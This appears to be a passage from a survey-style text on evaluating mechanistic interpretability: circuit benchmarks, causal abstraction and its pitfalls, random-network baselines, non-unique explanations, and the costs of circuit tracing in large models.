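Here m is the logit difference, C_k is a circuit containing a fraction k of the model's edges, N is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that a method can't gain from a lucky choice of size. They then calculate two scores:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f. A high value means that the method finds parts that help the model do the task.
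- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1. A low value means that the circuits behave like the whole model, including the parts that make it worse at the task.

If f were 1.2 at every size, CPR would be an excellent 1.2, but CMD would be 0.2 because the circuit outperforms the model.

The original version of EAP-IG did best on average. On the indirect-object task in Gemma 2 2B, its CMD was 0.04, compared with 0.69 for random circuits. Patching every edge exactly sometimes did worse than these estimates. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, exact patching scored 0.49 and EAP-IG scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run the slow exact method on too few examples, and that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many edges are missing.

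The benchmark also includes a small model trained to solve the indirect-object task with a known circuit, so the edges each method finds can be checked directly. The score is 1 if every true edge ranks above every other edge and about 0.5 for a random ranking. EAP-IG scored 0.71, plain EAP with average activations scored 0.78, and exact patching scored 0.28. This is only one model, but it shows that the method with the best faithfulness scores is not necessarily the best at finding the true edges.

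The track for variables tests whether part of a model plays the same role as a variable in a simple algorithm. Suppose the algorithm for 17 + 25 carries a 1 from the units to the tens. If researchers replace this carry with the 0 from 30 + 47, the algorithm gives 32 instead of 42. They then replace the activations in that part of the model with those from 30 + 47 and check whether the model also answers 32. The proportion of cases in which the two answers match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

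RAVEL, an earlier benchmark that MIB partly includes, applies this test to facts about cities. A method has to change a city's continent, for example, without also changing its country or language. Mueller and colleagues obtained these accuracies for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| What they patched | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 75% (85%) | 57% (67%) | 62% (70%) |
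| Selected raw coordinates | 66% (71%) | 53% (65%) | 54% (58%) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 64% (72%) | 49% (56%) | 53% (59%) |
| The whole activation | 48% (62%) | 49% (57%) | 45% (56%) |

DAS generally did best on the other tasks too, and sparse autoencoder features did no better overall than neurons. Mueller and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of any activation, including the residual stream, so the result doesn't show how autoencoder features compare with MLP neurons specifically. It is still evidence against using publicly available autoencoders to isolate concepts that researchers have already chosen. DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from examples of the variable and is trained for the same accuracy that the benchmark measures. DAS also produced the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2, so a high score is not enough evidence on its own.

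No method found a convincing carry variable. Results were no better than chance for Gemma and only slightly better than chance for Llama 3.1 8B. The models may not use that algorithm, or they may store the carry in a form that these methods cannot find.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports improvements on both tracks in a later competition that used the benchmark. For circuits, combining several methods helped, as did discarding parts whose measured effects were unstable. For variables, the large gains came from nonlinear methods. These gains are harder to interpret because a sufficiently flexible nonlinear method can also find an algorithm in a network that has never learned one.

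### Trying the method on an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some areas of its brain seemed to respond, because the software tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from interpretability research, where methods produced plausible explanations for neural networks with random weights.

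Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that saliency maps for images could still look convincing after they randomised a model's weights. Later researchers applied probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches to random networks and also got results that seemed meaningful. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that existing methods for matching a network to an algorithm can, in general, succeed on random networks. Causal experiments can therefore mislead too, although they avoid some of the problems with correlations.

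The remedy that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against alternatives. The simplest alternative is that the same method would do as well on an untrained network. Researchers randomise the weights B times, apply the method each time, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

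With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small number can provide a useful test.

When the test was applied to BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 random versions of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions.

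The other layers may still contain the information, because a word's embedding already contains clues about its part of speech, and many of these survive random processing. The comparison shows how much the trained layers add. In another experiment, probes on Pythia-160m predicted the location of named places. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. Probes did clearly better on the last trained layers than on the random ones, so training had added something.

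Besides using an untrained network for comparison, researchers can randomise a single block, shuffle the labels or use an early checkpoint, and each comparison tests something different. Beating an untrained network is a weak test, because an explanation can do so and still be wrong about the mechanism.

The wider proposal is that researchers state three choices before judging an explanation: which questions about the model it should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. For a circuit, the question might be what the model outputs when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. They then estimate the average error from a limited sample, so they should report the estimate's uncertainty. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them.

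Researchers using this approach can still choose questions that favour their own explanation, but readers can at least see the choice. The approach isn't meant for exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses instead of testing them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as limits on the capacity of probes and comparisons with random baselines, have been statistical corrections introduced one method at a time. This is its answer to the possible objection that the field needs better methods more than better statistics.

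### Barez and colleagues' five dimensions

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating every kind of mechanistic claim in the same five ways:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the parts' real effects? | Correlation between the scores and the effects of ablation |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Share of prompts on which ablating them has a meaningful effect |
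| Stability | Does the result survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds or paraphrased prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance after removing them, or after removing everything else |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of what the model will do |

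Some of these terms have different meanings from the ones Wang and colleagues gave them. The 87% that Wang and colleagues report under faithfulness is what Barez and colleagues call sufficiency, which belongs to causal validity:

sufficiency = performance with everything else ablated / normal performance

necessity = 1 − (performance with the parts ablated / normal performance)

A necessity score can understate how much a component normally contributes. Disabling the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 5%, so their necessity is only 0.05, although they normally produce much of that difference. Specificity is the effect on the chosen behaviour divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of others. If an ablation lowers the target score by 3 and two control scores by 0.5 each, specificity is 3/4, or 0.75.

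The protocol has five steps:

1. Choose the model, layers and behaviour, and decide what will count as success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions, single neurons or supervised probes.
3. Apply the method with different random seeds and settings.
4. Measure all five dimensions.
5. Report every result, including failures and parts of the behaviour that remain unexplained.

An untrained copy of the model isn't among the baselines they list, but it would fit naturally into the second step.

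Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other measures could be equally valid and that thresholds for success may be arbitrary. Some of their ratios become extreme when the denominator is close to zero. A full evaluation may be impractical for large studies, particularly because human judgements are slow and subjective. A method that does well on factual recall may also do badly on reasoning. The framework is therefore more useful as a list of what to report than as a way to give each method a single grade.

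### A checklist for reading a circuit paper

- What exactly did the researchers ablate, and what did they put in its place? Does the test match the way they describe the circuit?
- How much do the results vary between prompts, and what happens on the worst ones?
- Did they remove parts of the circuit from both the circuit and the whole model to look for missing backups?
- If they patched a learned direction, did they compare it with patching the whole activation and trace its effect on later layers?
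- How well do random circuits of the same size do, and what does the method find in an untrained network?
- Does the result hold with other random seeds, paraphrased prompts and reasonable changes to the settings?
- Did the explanation predict anything about new inputs that the researchers then confirmed?

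## What counts as an explanation

Researchers disagree about whether a circuit that passes every check on that list explains the behaviour. Some say it does if the network and a simple algorithm respond the same way when researchers change corresponding steps in each. Critics reply that such matches are too easy to find, and that several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. Others accept several explanations as long as each helps people predict and control the model. Still others want an explanation to have further qualities, such as simplicity.

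### Matching a network to an algorithm

The formal version of the first view is causal abstraction. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. A person might add the first two and then the third:

S = x + y

output = S + z

The algorithm adds three numbers by computing S, the sum of the first two, and then adding the third. The hypothesis is that the network does the same and stores S at some location L, such as a set of neurons. Researchers test this with an interchange intervention. They run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activations at L with those from (4, 5, 6). S is 9 for the second input, so if the hypothesis is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of the usual 6. An output of 15 would suggest that L holds the total of all three numbers, and an output of 9 would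 suggest that it holds only one of them. The MIB benchmark uses this kind of swap to look for a carry.

The general definition needs a mapping from the network to the algorithm. In the version by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers sort the neurons into separate groups, one for each variable in the algorithm and one for the neurons that the algorithm ignores. For each variable, a function converts the group's activations into the variable's value. Call the whole translation τ, and let ω(i) be the change to the algorithm that corresponds to a change i in the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted change,

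τ(network run with change i) = algorithm run with change ω(i)

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy instead of a pass or fail. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore describes mechanistic interpretability of large models as a search for approximate causal abstractions.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue for treating a match between an algorithm and a network's internal steps as an explanation. They adopt the view that explaining an event means identifying what made a difference to it and what would have happened otherwise. A matched algorithm does this for the network's internal steps, as would the full list of weights, but nobody could follow that list.

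A model can also fail this test. In their 2021 case study, Geiger, Lu and colleagues used a difficult set of logical inference problems. A BERT model solved 88% of them, and its activations partly matched the algorithm that generated the labels. An LSTM, an older type of network, solved 46% and showed no such match.

Requiring each variable to have its own group of neurons turned out to be too strict. In one task with two pairs of objects, the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. In a hand-built network, two neurons can compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero only when the first two objects are equal, so together they encode whether the first pair matches. Geiger and colleagues found no such groups in a network that had learned the task through training, but they did find the variables with DAS, which in effect rotates the activation space. Current definitions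 therefore let researchers transform the activations with an alignment map before looking for the variables. Researchers mostly disagree about how complicated this map may be.

### When the mapping does the work

Even a rotation can do some of the computation. A network could store x, y and z in three units and add all of them in one step at the output, without ever computing x + y separately. If researchers patch from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) along the diagonal between the first two units, the units become (4, 5, 3) and the output is 12. The network passes the test for an algorithm that adds x and y first and z later, and it does so on every pair of inputs. Its output does depend on x and y only through their sum, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network adds them in a separate first step.

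Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
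- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable. They show that transformers almost certainly meet the second condition before training, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

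The result is easier to understand if the map is thought of as a lookup table. Each input produces a unique activation, so a complicated enough map can identify the input and assign it whatever values the algorithm would compute. After a swap, the map can produce an activation that makes the network give the required output. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, while the network only has to keep its inputs distinct.

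Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map: one that uses the neurons as they are, one that rotates the activations, and a nonlinear one that is a small neural network. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested where the network kept the relevant variables. Nonlinear maps were close to perfectly accurate in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights.

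They repeated the test on the indirect-object task, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, and also matched it to the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training.

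The best reply is that the theorem proves a suitable map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed. Testing on new names is a useful check, but an ordinary test set isn't enough, because the maps for untrained models had succeeded on new examples with familiar names. Sutter and colleagues also found no map that matched the equality network to an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else at the end. Accuracy stayed near 50%, which they attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map.

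Researchers can also restrict the map, allowing only rotations if they have reason to think the model encodes the variable linearly. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally. Researchers who suspect a nonlinear encoding can report how accuracy changes as the map becomes more complex, or use control tasks to measure how much the map can memorise. These remedies come from the earlier debate about probes, which never produced an agreed limit on complexity.

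Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar problem in philosophy, arguing that if almost any mapping counts, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard respond that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps, and that what we want from an explanation should determine the class. They think prediction and generalisation are the most useful guides. In 2025 they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encoded nonlinearly, which supports starting with linear maps. On their account, though, agreement under interventions is not enough to establish which algorithm a network implements.

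### Parasite features

Linear maps can mislead in less obvious ways than the three-unit network suggests. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, begin with an English model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. Suppose its activations also separate male from female subjects, along a direction that has nothing to do with verbs. Let the first coordinate encode gender and the second control the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive ones for "are":

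man = (−2, −1)

woman = (2, −1)

Patching from "woman" into "man" along the diagonal gives (0, 1), so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The subject's gender doesn't control the verb's number in English or in the model, but the patch makes it look as if it does. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, which combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

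They prove that a linear map can always do this if the inputs form sufficiently tight and separate clusters along the first direction, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found the gender feature in pythia-1b using a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two dimensions.

Nobody would propose that rule seriously, so a second experiment matters more. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, but rotations had failed to find a variable for carrying a 1. The slightly more flexible map found one. Swapping its value between problems changed the tens digit as the school method predicts, so that 27 + 64 became 81 instead of 91. But removing the variable's two dimensions from the activations only reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions had no noticeable effect. Llama therefore hardly relies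 on this variable to add, even though changing it can change the answer. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other layers might have made up for the loss. But they could also use the same variable to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which no carrying step would do.

They suggest checking for parasites by moving activations around the two-dimensional plane and recording the outputs. For the carry feature, the axis that separated the prompts was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. For subject-verb agreement, which is a real feature, singular prompts already lay in the region where the model writes singular verbs, and plural prompts lay in the region where it writes plural verbs.

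### Many explanations for one small network

The objections so far concern explanations that seem to be wrong. Another problem may be that too many explanations pass the tests. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense, with only one explanation of a given behaviour passing a given set of tests.

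They studied tiny networks that compute logic functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

| a | b | a OR b | NOT (a AND b) | XOR, if both are 1 | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | XOR, if either is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
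| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms produce identical outputs, so nobody can tell them apart by testing the four inputs. But their intermediate steps differ, so looking inside a network might show which one it uses.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search systematically for possible explanations. In the first of two searches, they started with circuits, running every possible subnetwork by itself, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. For example, a neuron with the activation a + b has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. It is an OR gate if anything above 0.5 counts as "on", and an AND gate if the cutoff is 1.5. The 85 circuits had 45,543 readings in which all the gates fitted together, an average of about 536 per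 circuit.

One study started with candidate algorithms, listing 56 formulas for XOR and testing two of them for causal alignment with a network. Both reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Even after excluding mappings that were narrower versions of others, the study found 159 perfect ways to match the two formulas' steps to groups of neurons. The interventions therefore did not show which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

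No network had only one interpretation of its circuits, and the number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms.

These networks have far more capacity than XOR requires and are trained on only four distinct inputs, apart from noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained them on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though the decline levelled off after four functions. Language models use their neurons for many more tasks, so the problem may be less severe there. However, a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

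Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can look for alternatives to a circuit they have found. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternatives are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. This would make explanations least certain for borderline decisions, which may be the ones people most want explained.

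Simplicity is not enough to single out one explanation. When Méloux and colleagues kept only the sparsest circuits in their experiments, more than one candidate remained, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They think a stricter use of causal abstraction might help, in which researchers account for every state of the network and justify whatever they leave out.

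### Whether one explanation is enough

One could also accept several explanations. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic position that explanations need only help people predict or control a model, so if two do this equally well, it doesn't matter which is true.

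The comparison with physics works only if the explanations agree wherever people will use them. If two separate circuits in a network can each compute XOR, an explanation that mentions only one will predict the right outputs. But disabling that circuit leaves the behaviour intact, as with the name mover heads and their backups, so the explanation is useful for prediction but not for control.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that explanations that fit the available data equally well can differ without limit on untested data. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. It adds that a company submitting such an explanation to a regulator could choose, even unintentionally, which explanation the regulator sees.

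The pragmatic position is therefore reasonable for a stated purpose. A researcher who claims only that a feature can change a model's answer by ten doesn't need to rule out every other explanation, but a claim that the model carries a 1 needs much more evidence. The Llama experiment shows that being able to control the answer isn't enough to support that claim.

### What philosophers of science would ask for

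Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they don't choose between them by accuracy alone. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi apply this idea to neural networks in two papers from 2025. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they give four conditions that a mechanistic explanation must meet. It must concern the model itself rather than the wider system around it, refer to things that exist in the model, trace a causal chain from input to output, and make claims that could turn out to be false. A probe's accuracy fails the causal condition. "The model refused because its developers trained it to" may be true, but it leaves out the causal chain inside the model.

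The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, draws on several traditions in the philosophy of science to assess what makes a mechanistic explanation good. Bayesians prefer explanations that predict the evidence precisely and were plausible to begin with. Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as criteria. David Deutsch argued that a good explanation is hard to vary, because changing any detail would spoil it. In a fourth tradition, good explanations follow from general laws.

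The explanations in the XOR experiment do poorly by Deutsch's criterion that a good explanation is hard to vary. A researcher can swap one circuit for another, or an OR gate for an AND gate, and still pass every test, so the details explain very little. The account of name mover heads in GPT-2 does better because Wang and colleagues showed in a separate test that these heads copy names.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compact proofs are a promising way to combine several of these virtues. A researcher uses an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy. Without an explanation, the proof might have to check every input. A good explanation makes the proof much shorter while keeping the bound close to the model's real accuracy. The early demonstrations, however, used very small transformers.

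Virtues can also conflict. Huang and colleagues' three-line program is far simpler than the one they started with, but it may disagree with the model on up to 10% of inputs. A list of virtues doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field still has no clear definition of simplicity. They also state that the whole enterprise depends on the assumption that people can understand the explanations networks contain.

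Iwan Williams and colleagues argue more broadly, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), that philosophers should help to clarify the field's concepts throughout the research, for example when researchers decide how to divide up a network or what counts as deception. A sceptic might doubt that this would change any experiments. Work on representation suggests that it could. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property:

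- It carries information about the property.
- The system uses that information for the task.
- It can get the property wrong.

Researchers use probes to test for the first condition and interventions to test for the second, but few of the studies discussed so far test for the third. To test for it, researchers would look for inputs where the model internally represents one thing as another and its answer matches that incorrect representation.

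The third condition also gives a reason to prefer a simple algorithm that fits slightly less well. Suppose the network that compares pairs of objects wrongly classifies one unequal pair as equal. An algorithm that included this exception would match the network perfectly, but by that algorithm's standard the network would be working correctly. With the simpler algorithm, researchers can explain the wrong answer as the result of misclassifying that pair.

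### Concepts and propositions

David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers who know which concepts a model represents may still not know which claims the model treats as true. A proposition is a complete claim, such as "Austin is the capital of Texas". People explain one another's behaviour in terms of their attitudes to propositions, chiefly beliefs and desires, and Chalmers argues that explanations of AI systems will need something similar.

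A list of active features doesn't show how the concepts fit together, or whether the model accepts a claim, rejects it or is only repeating it. For example, features for Dallas, Texas and capital cities could all be active while a model processes either "Dallas is the capital of Texas" or "Dallas is not the capital of Texas". Chalmers proposes a long-term goal called thought logging, in which a system would record an AI's relevant attitudes over time. An entry might give a proposition and the probability that the model assigns to it.

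Chalmers's proposal would still apply if language models had no beliefs like ours, since states that play a similar role in guiding behaviour would also be worth recording. A more serious problem is that the proposal is hard to carry out. A probe can test whether a model treats a statement as true, but only if researchers have thought of that statement. The descriptions from natural language autoencoders come closer to what Chalmers wants, but they are often partly false, and a sentence about a topic in the text may not be something the model believes.

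### Four questions about one addition

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for studying a system such as the brain: what it computes and why that is useful, which representations and algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the algorithm. Causal abstraction mainly concerns the algorithm and how it relates to the parts. Interpretability surveys often use "mechanism" for answers to four narrower questions: where a computation happens, what the activations there represent, which algorithm the model follows, and why training produced it. Marr's levels cover the first three, but his "why" refers to a computation's purpose rather than how it developed.

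An experiment by Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, shows why these questions need separate answers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They then used DAS to search 256 dimensions of the residual stream at each layer for the separate numbers, the sums of two of them, and the total.

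Researchers could find each of the three numbers separately in GPT-2 up to layer 4, but only their total by layer 11. This shows roughly where the addition happens, but not what the activations represent along the way. The test for the total is misleading on that question because it succeeded perfectly at every layer, including the early ones where GPT-2 had not yet added anything. Its 256 dimensions are enough to carry everything about the three numbers that affects the answer. Conversely, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions between a network and an algorithm need not show where the network represents each variable.

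In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted the activations better than the other two partial sums did, but imperfectly. Even if it had fitted perfectly, and we knew the activations represented that sum, we still wouldn't know how GPT-2 had obtained it. It might have memorised a table of 100 sums, or used waves, as the small transformer trained on modular arithmetic did.

We can't assume that a network follows the same steps for every input. Pîslar and colleagues think it doesn't, and propose combining several simple algorithms and assigning each input to the one that fits it best. They leave some inputs without any internal account, because explaining more inputs makes the explanation less accurate. An algorithm with no intermediate steps would fit every input, but only because it doesn't describe anything inside the network.

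None of this explains why training favoured the first two numbers. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the cause is GPT-2's attention, which lets the model use the first number, but not the third, when it processes the second. This is plausible, but experiments on the finished model can't confirm it. Researchers would have to train other versions, for example with attention in both directions, and see whether the preference disappeared.

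## Larger models, other models and the cost of the work

GPT-2 Small, the model in many of these experiments, has 144 attention heads. Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022, has 5,120 heads and 70 billion parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether methods developed on small models still work at that size. The researchers could locate the components behind a behaviour much as in small models, but had more trouble working out what those components compute.

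### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

The behaviour was choosing the right letter in MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. Smaller versions of Chinchilla cannot do this. The table gives their accuracy when the researchers scored the letter and when they scored the text of the answer:

| Parameters | Letter | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
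| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Random guessing would give 25% accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model seems to encode some of the answers without being able to match them to letters, so researchers could not have studied this matching ability in it.

Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each component adds directly to the logit of the correct answer letter, compared with the average for the four answer letters. 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. Patching all 45 from a prompt with a different correct answer recovered most of the model's accuracy on that prompt.

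Some of these were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. Earlier heads supply the queries of these heads with information from the text of the right answer. (The study of harmful multiple-choice requests found heads that do a similar job in Claude 3.5 Haiku.) Reducing the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions did not make the heads less effective. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item".

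The heads apparently use both an option's position in the list and the identity of its letter. Removing the introduction or changing the punctuation between the options made no significant difference. But when random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, patching the reduced queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly at the task and these heads hardly seemed to help. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program to describe a head, but warned that names such as "item number" were only roughly right.

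Most of the circuit remained unknown, including how Chinchilla identifies the correct answer. The researchers chose not to study that question and used only six topics on which the model did well. Even with this narrow scope, they called the manual work "very labor intensive" and recommended automating it.

### How often circuit tracing works

Attribution graphs automate much of the search. In 2025, the Anthropic researchers who developed them said that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, mainly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They were judging their own method, with no fixed standard for "satisfying", and even their successful graphs explained only part of the computation. The figure can't simply be applied to today's far more capable models. In 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that attempts at complete understanding had still produced results mainly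 in small, controlled settings.

Other groups have repeated the method, mostly on small models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reviewed this work in August 2025 for five organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire. In Gemma 2 2B they found the same two routes from Dallas to Austin as in Claude. This suggests the method is reproducible, but small models do fewer things that need a complicated explanation. The reviewers also report that error terms, which represent whatever the learned features miss, often prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

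The graphs originally left attention unexplained, which made them nearly useless for questions like those studied in Chinchilla. By 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, offered graphs that also break attention into readable parts. They were available for Qwen3-1.7B, a model about forty times smaller than Chinchilla.

### Computing, storage and reading time

Circuit tracing usually requires a transcoder, the learned dictionary that stands in for the model's MLPs. Anthropic's researchers estimated what it would cost to train a cross-layer transcoder for two open models, in hours on an H100, a type of chip used for AI:

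| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

The second model is about four times larger, but its transcoder costs 18 times as much because it also has more features and trains on more text. Each feature needs one vector to read from its own layer and another for every layer it writes to. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and 2,304 dimensions, so a feature has 14.5 vectors on average:

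2 million × 14.5 × 2,304 ≈ 67 billion parameters

The dictionary is therefore about 25 times the size of the model it is used to explain. Storage is also a problem, since saving the inputs and outputs of all 26 MLPs for a billion tokens would take about 240 terabytes at two bytes per number.

Separate transcoders for each layer are much smaller than a cross-layer transcoder, since each feature needs only two vectors. Anthropic's researchers measured how much of the influence on an answer passes through features instead of error terms. With 10 million features each, the cross-layer version scored 0.61 and the separate ones 0.37. Lindsey and colleagues also found the separate ones worse on GPT-2, but not dramatically. Arora and colleagues trace neurons instead, so they don't need to train a dictionary.

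Making a graph also takes memory. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses graphs from Gemma 2 2B to judge whether the model's code is correct. On a single chip, it keeps at most 8,192 features and skips any prompt longer than 550 characters, which excludes many ordinary programming tasks.

A person then has to read the graph. Anthropic's researchers say that a trained reader can sometimes spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours. Confirming it with experiments takes longer. This is much faster than starting a research project from scratch, but slow for a single prompt of perhaps a few dozen words.

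These costs encourage researchers to choose short prompts and well-defined tasks, a practice critics call streetlight interpretability. Lieberum and colleagues' choice of task is an example. It is reasonable to start where the methods are most likely to work, but a success rate on such tasks probably overstates how well the methods would work on the tasks models ordinarily perform.

### Looking for the same neurons in another model

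The work would be cheaper if researchers could reuse their findings. Rai and colleagues make universality the third branch of their roadmap for this reason. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, show how such a study works:

1. Choose how the models differ. Gurnee and colleagues changed only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights. They expected larger changes, such as new training data, to leave less in common.
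2. Decide what counts as a match. Models could have the same outputs, algorithm, information or individual components. This study looked for neurons that are active on the same inputs.
3. Run all the models on the same text, here 100 million tokens, and find each neuron's closest match in every other model.
4. Repeat the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other models, to see how close a match to expect without real neurons.
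5. Interpret the neurons that match and test what they do.

The score for neuron i is its average advantage over the mixed neurons:

excess(i) = average over models m of [ max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ_mixed(i, j) ]

Here ρ is the correlation between two neurons' activations, and j runs over the neurons in model m. If a neuron's best matches in four other models have correlations of 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and mixed neurons reach 0.2 each time, its excess is 0.6.

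Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1.27%) qualified, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160m and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. They acknowledge that the cutoff is arbitrary, but neuron labels for one model would clearly be a poor guide to the neurons of another, even one with the same design and training data.

The few universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. One is active when the previous token contains a comma, and another makes the model less likely to write a year between 1700 and 2050. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages. Ablating them significantly increased the loss, so the models' predictions depend on them. Researchers could reasonably label these neurons first.

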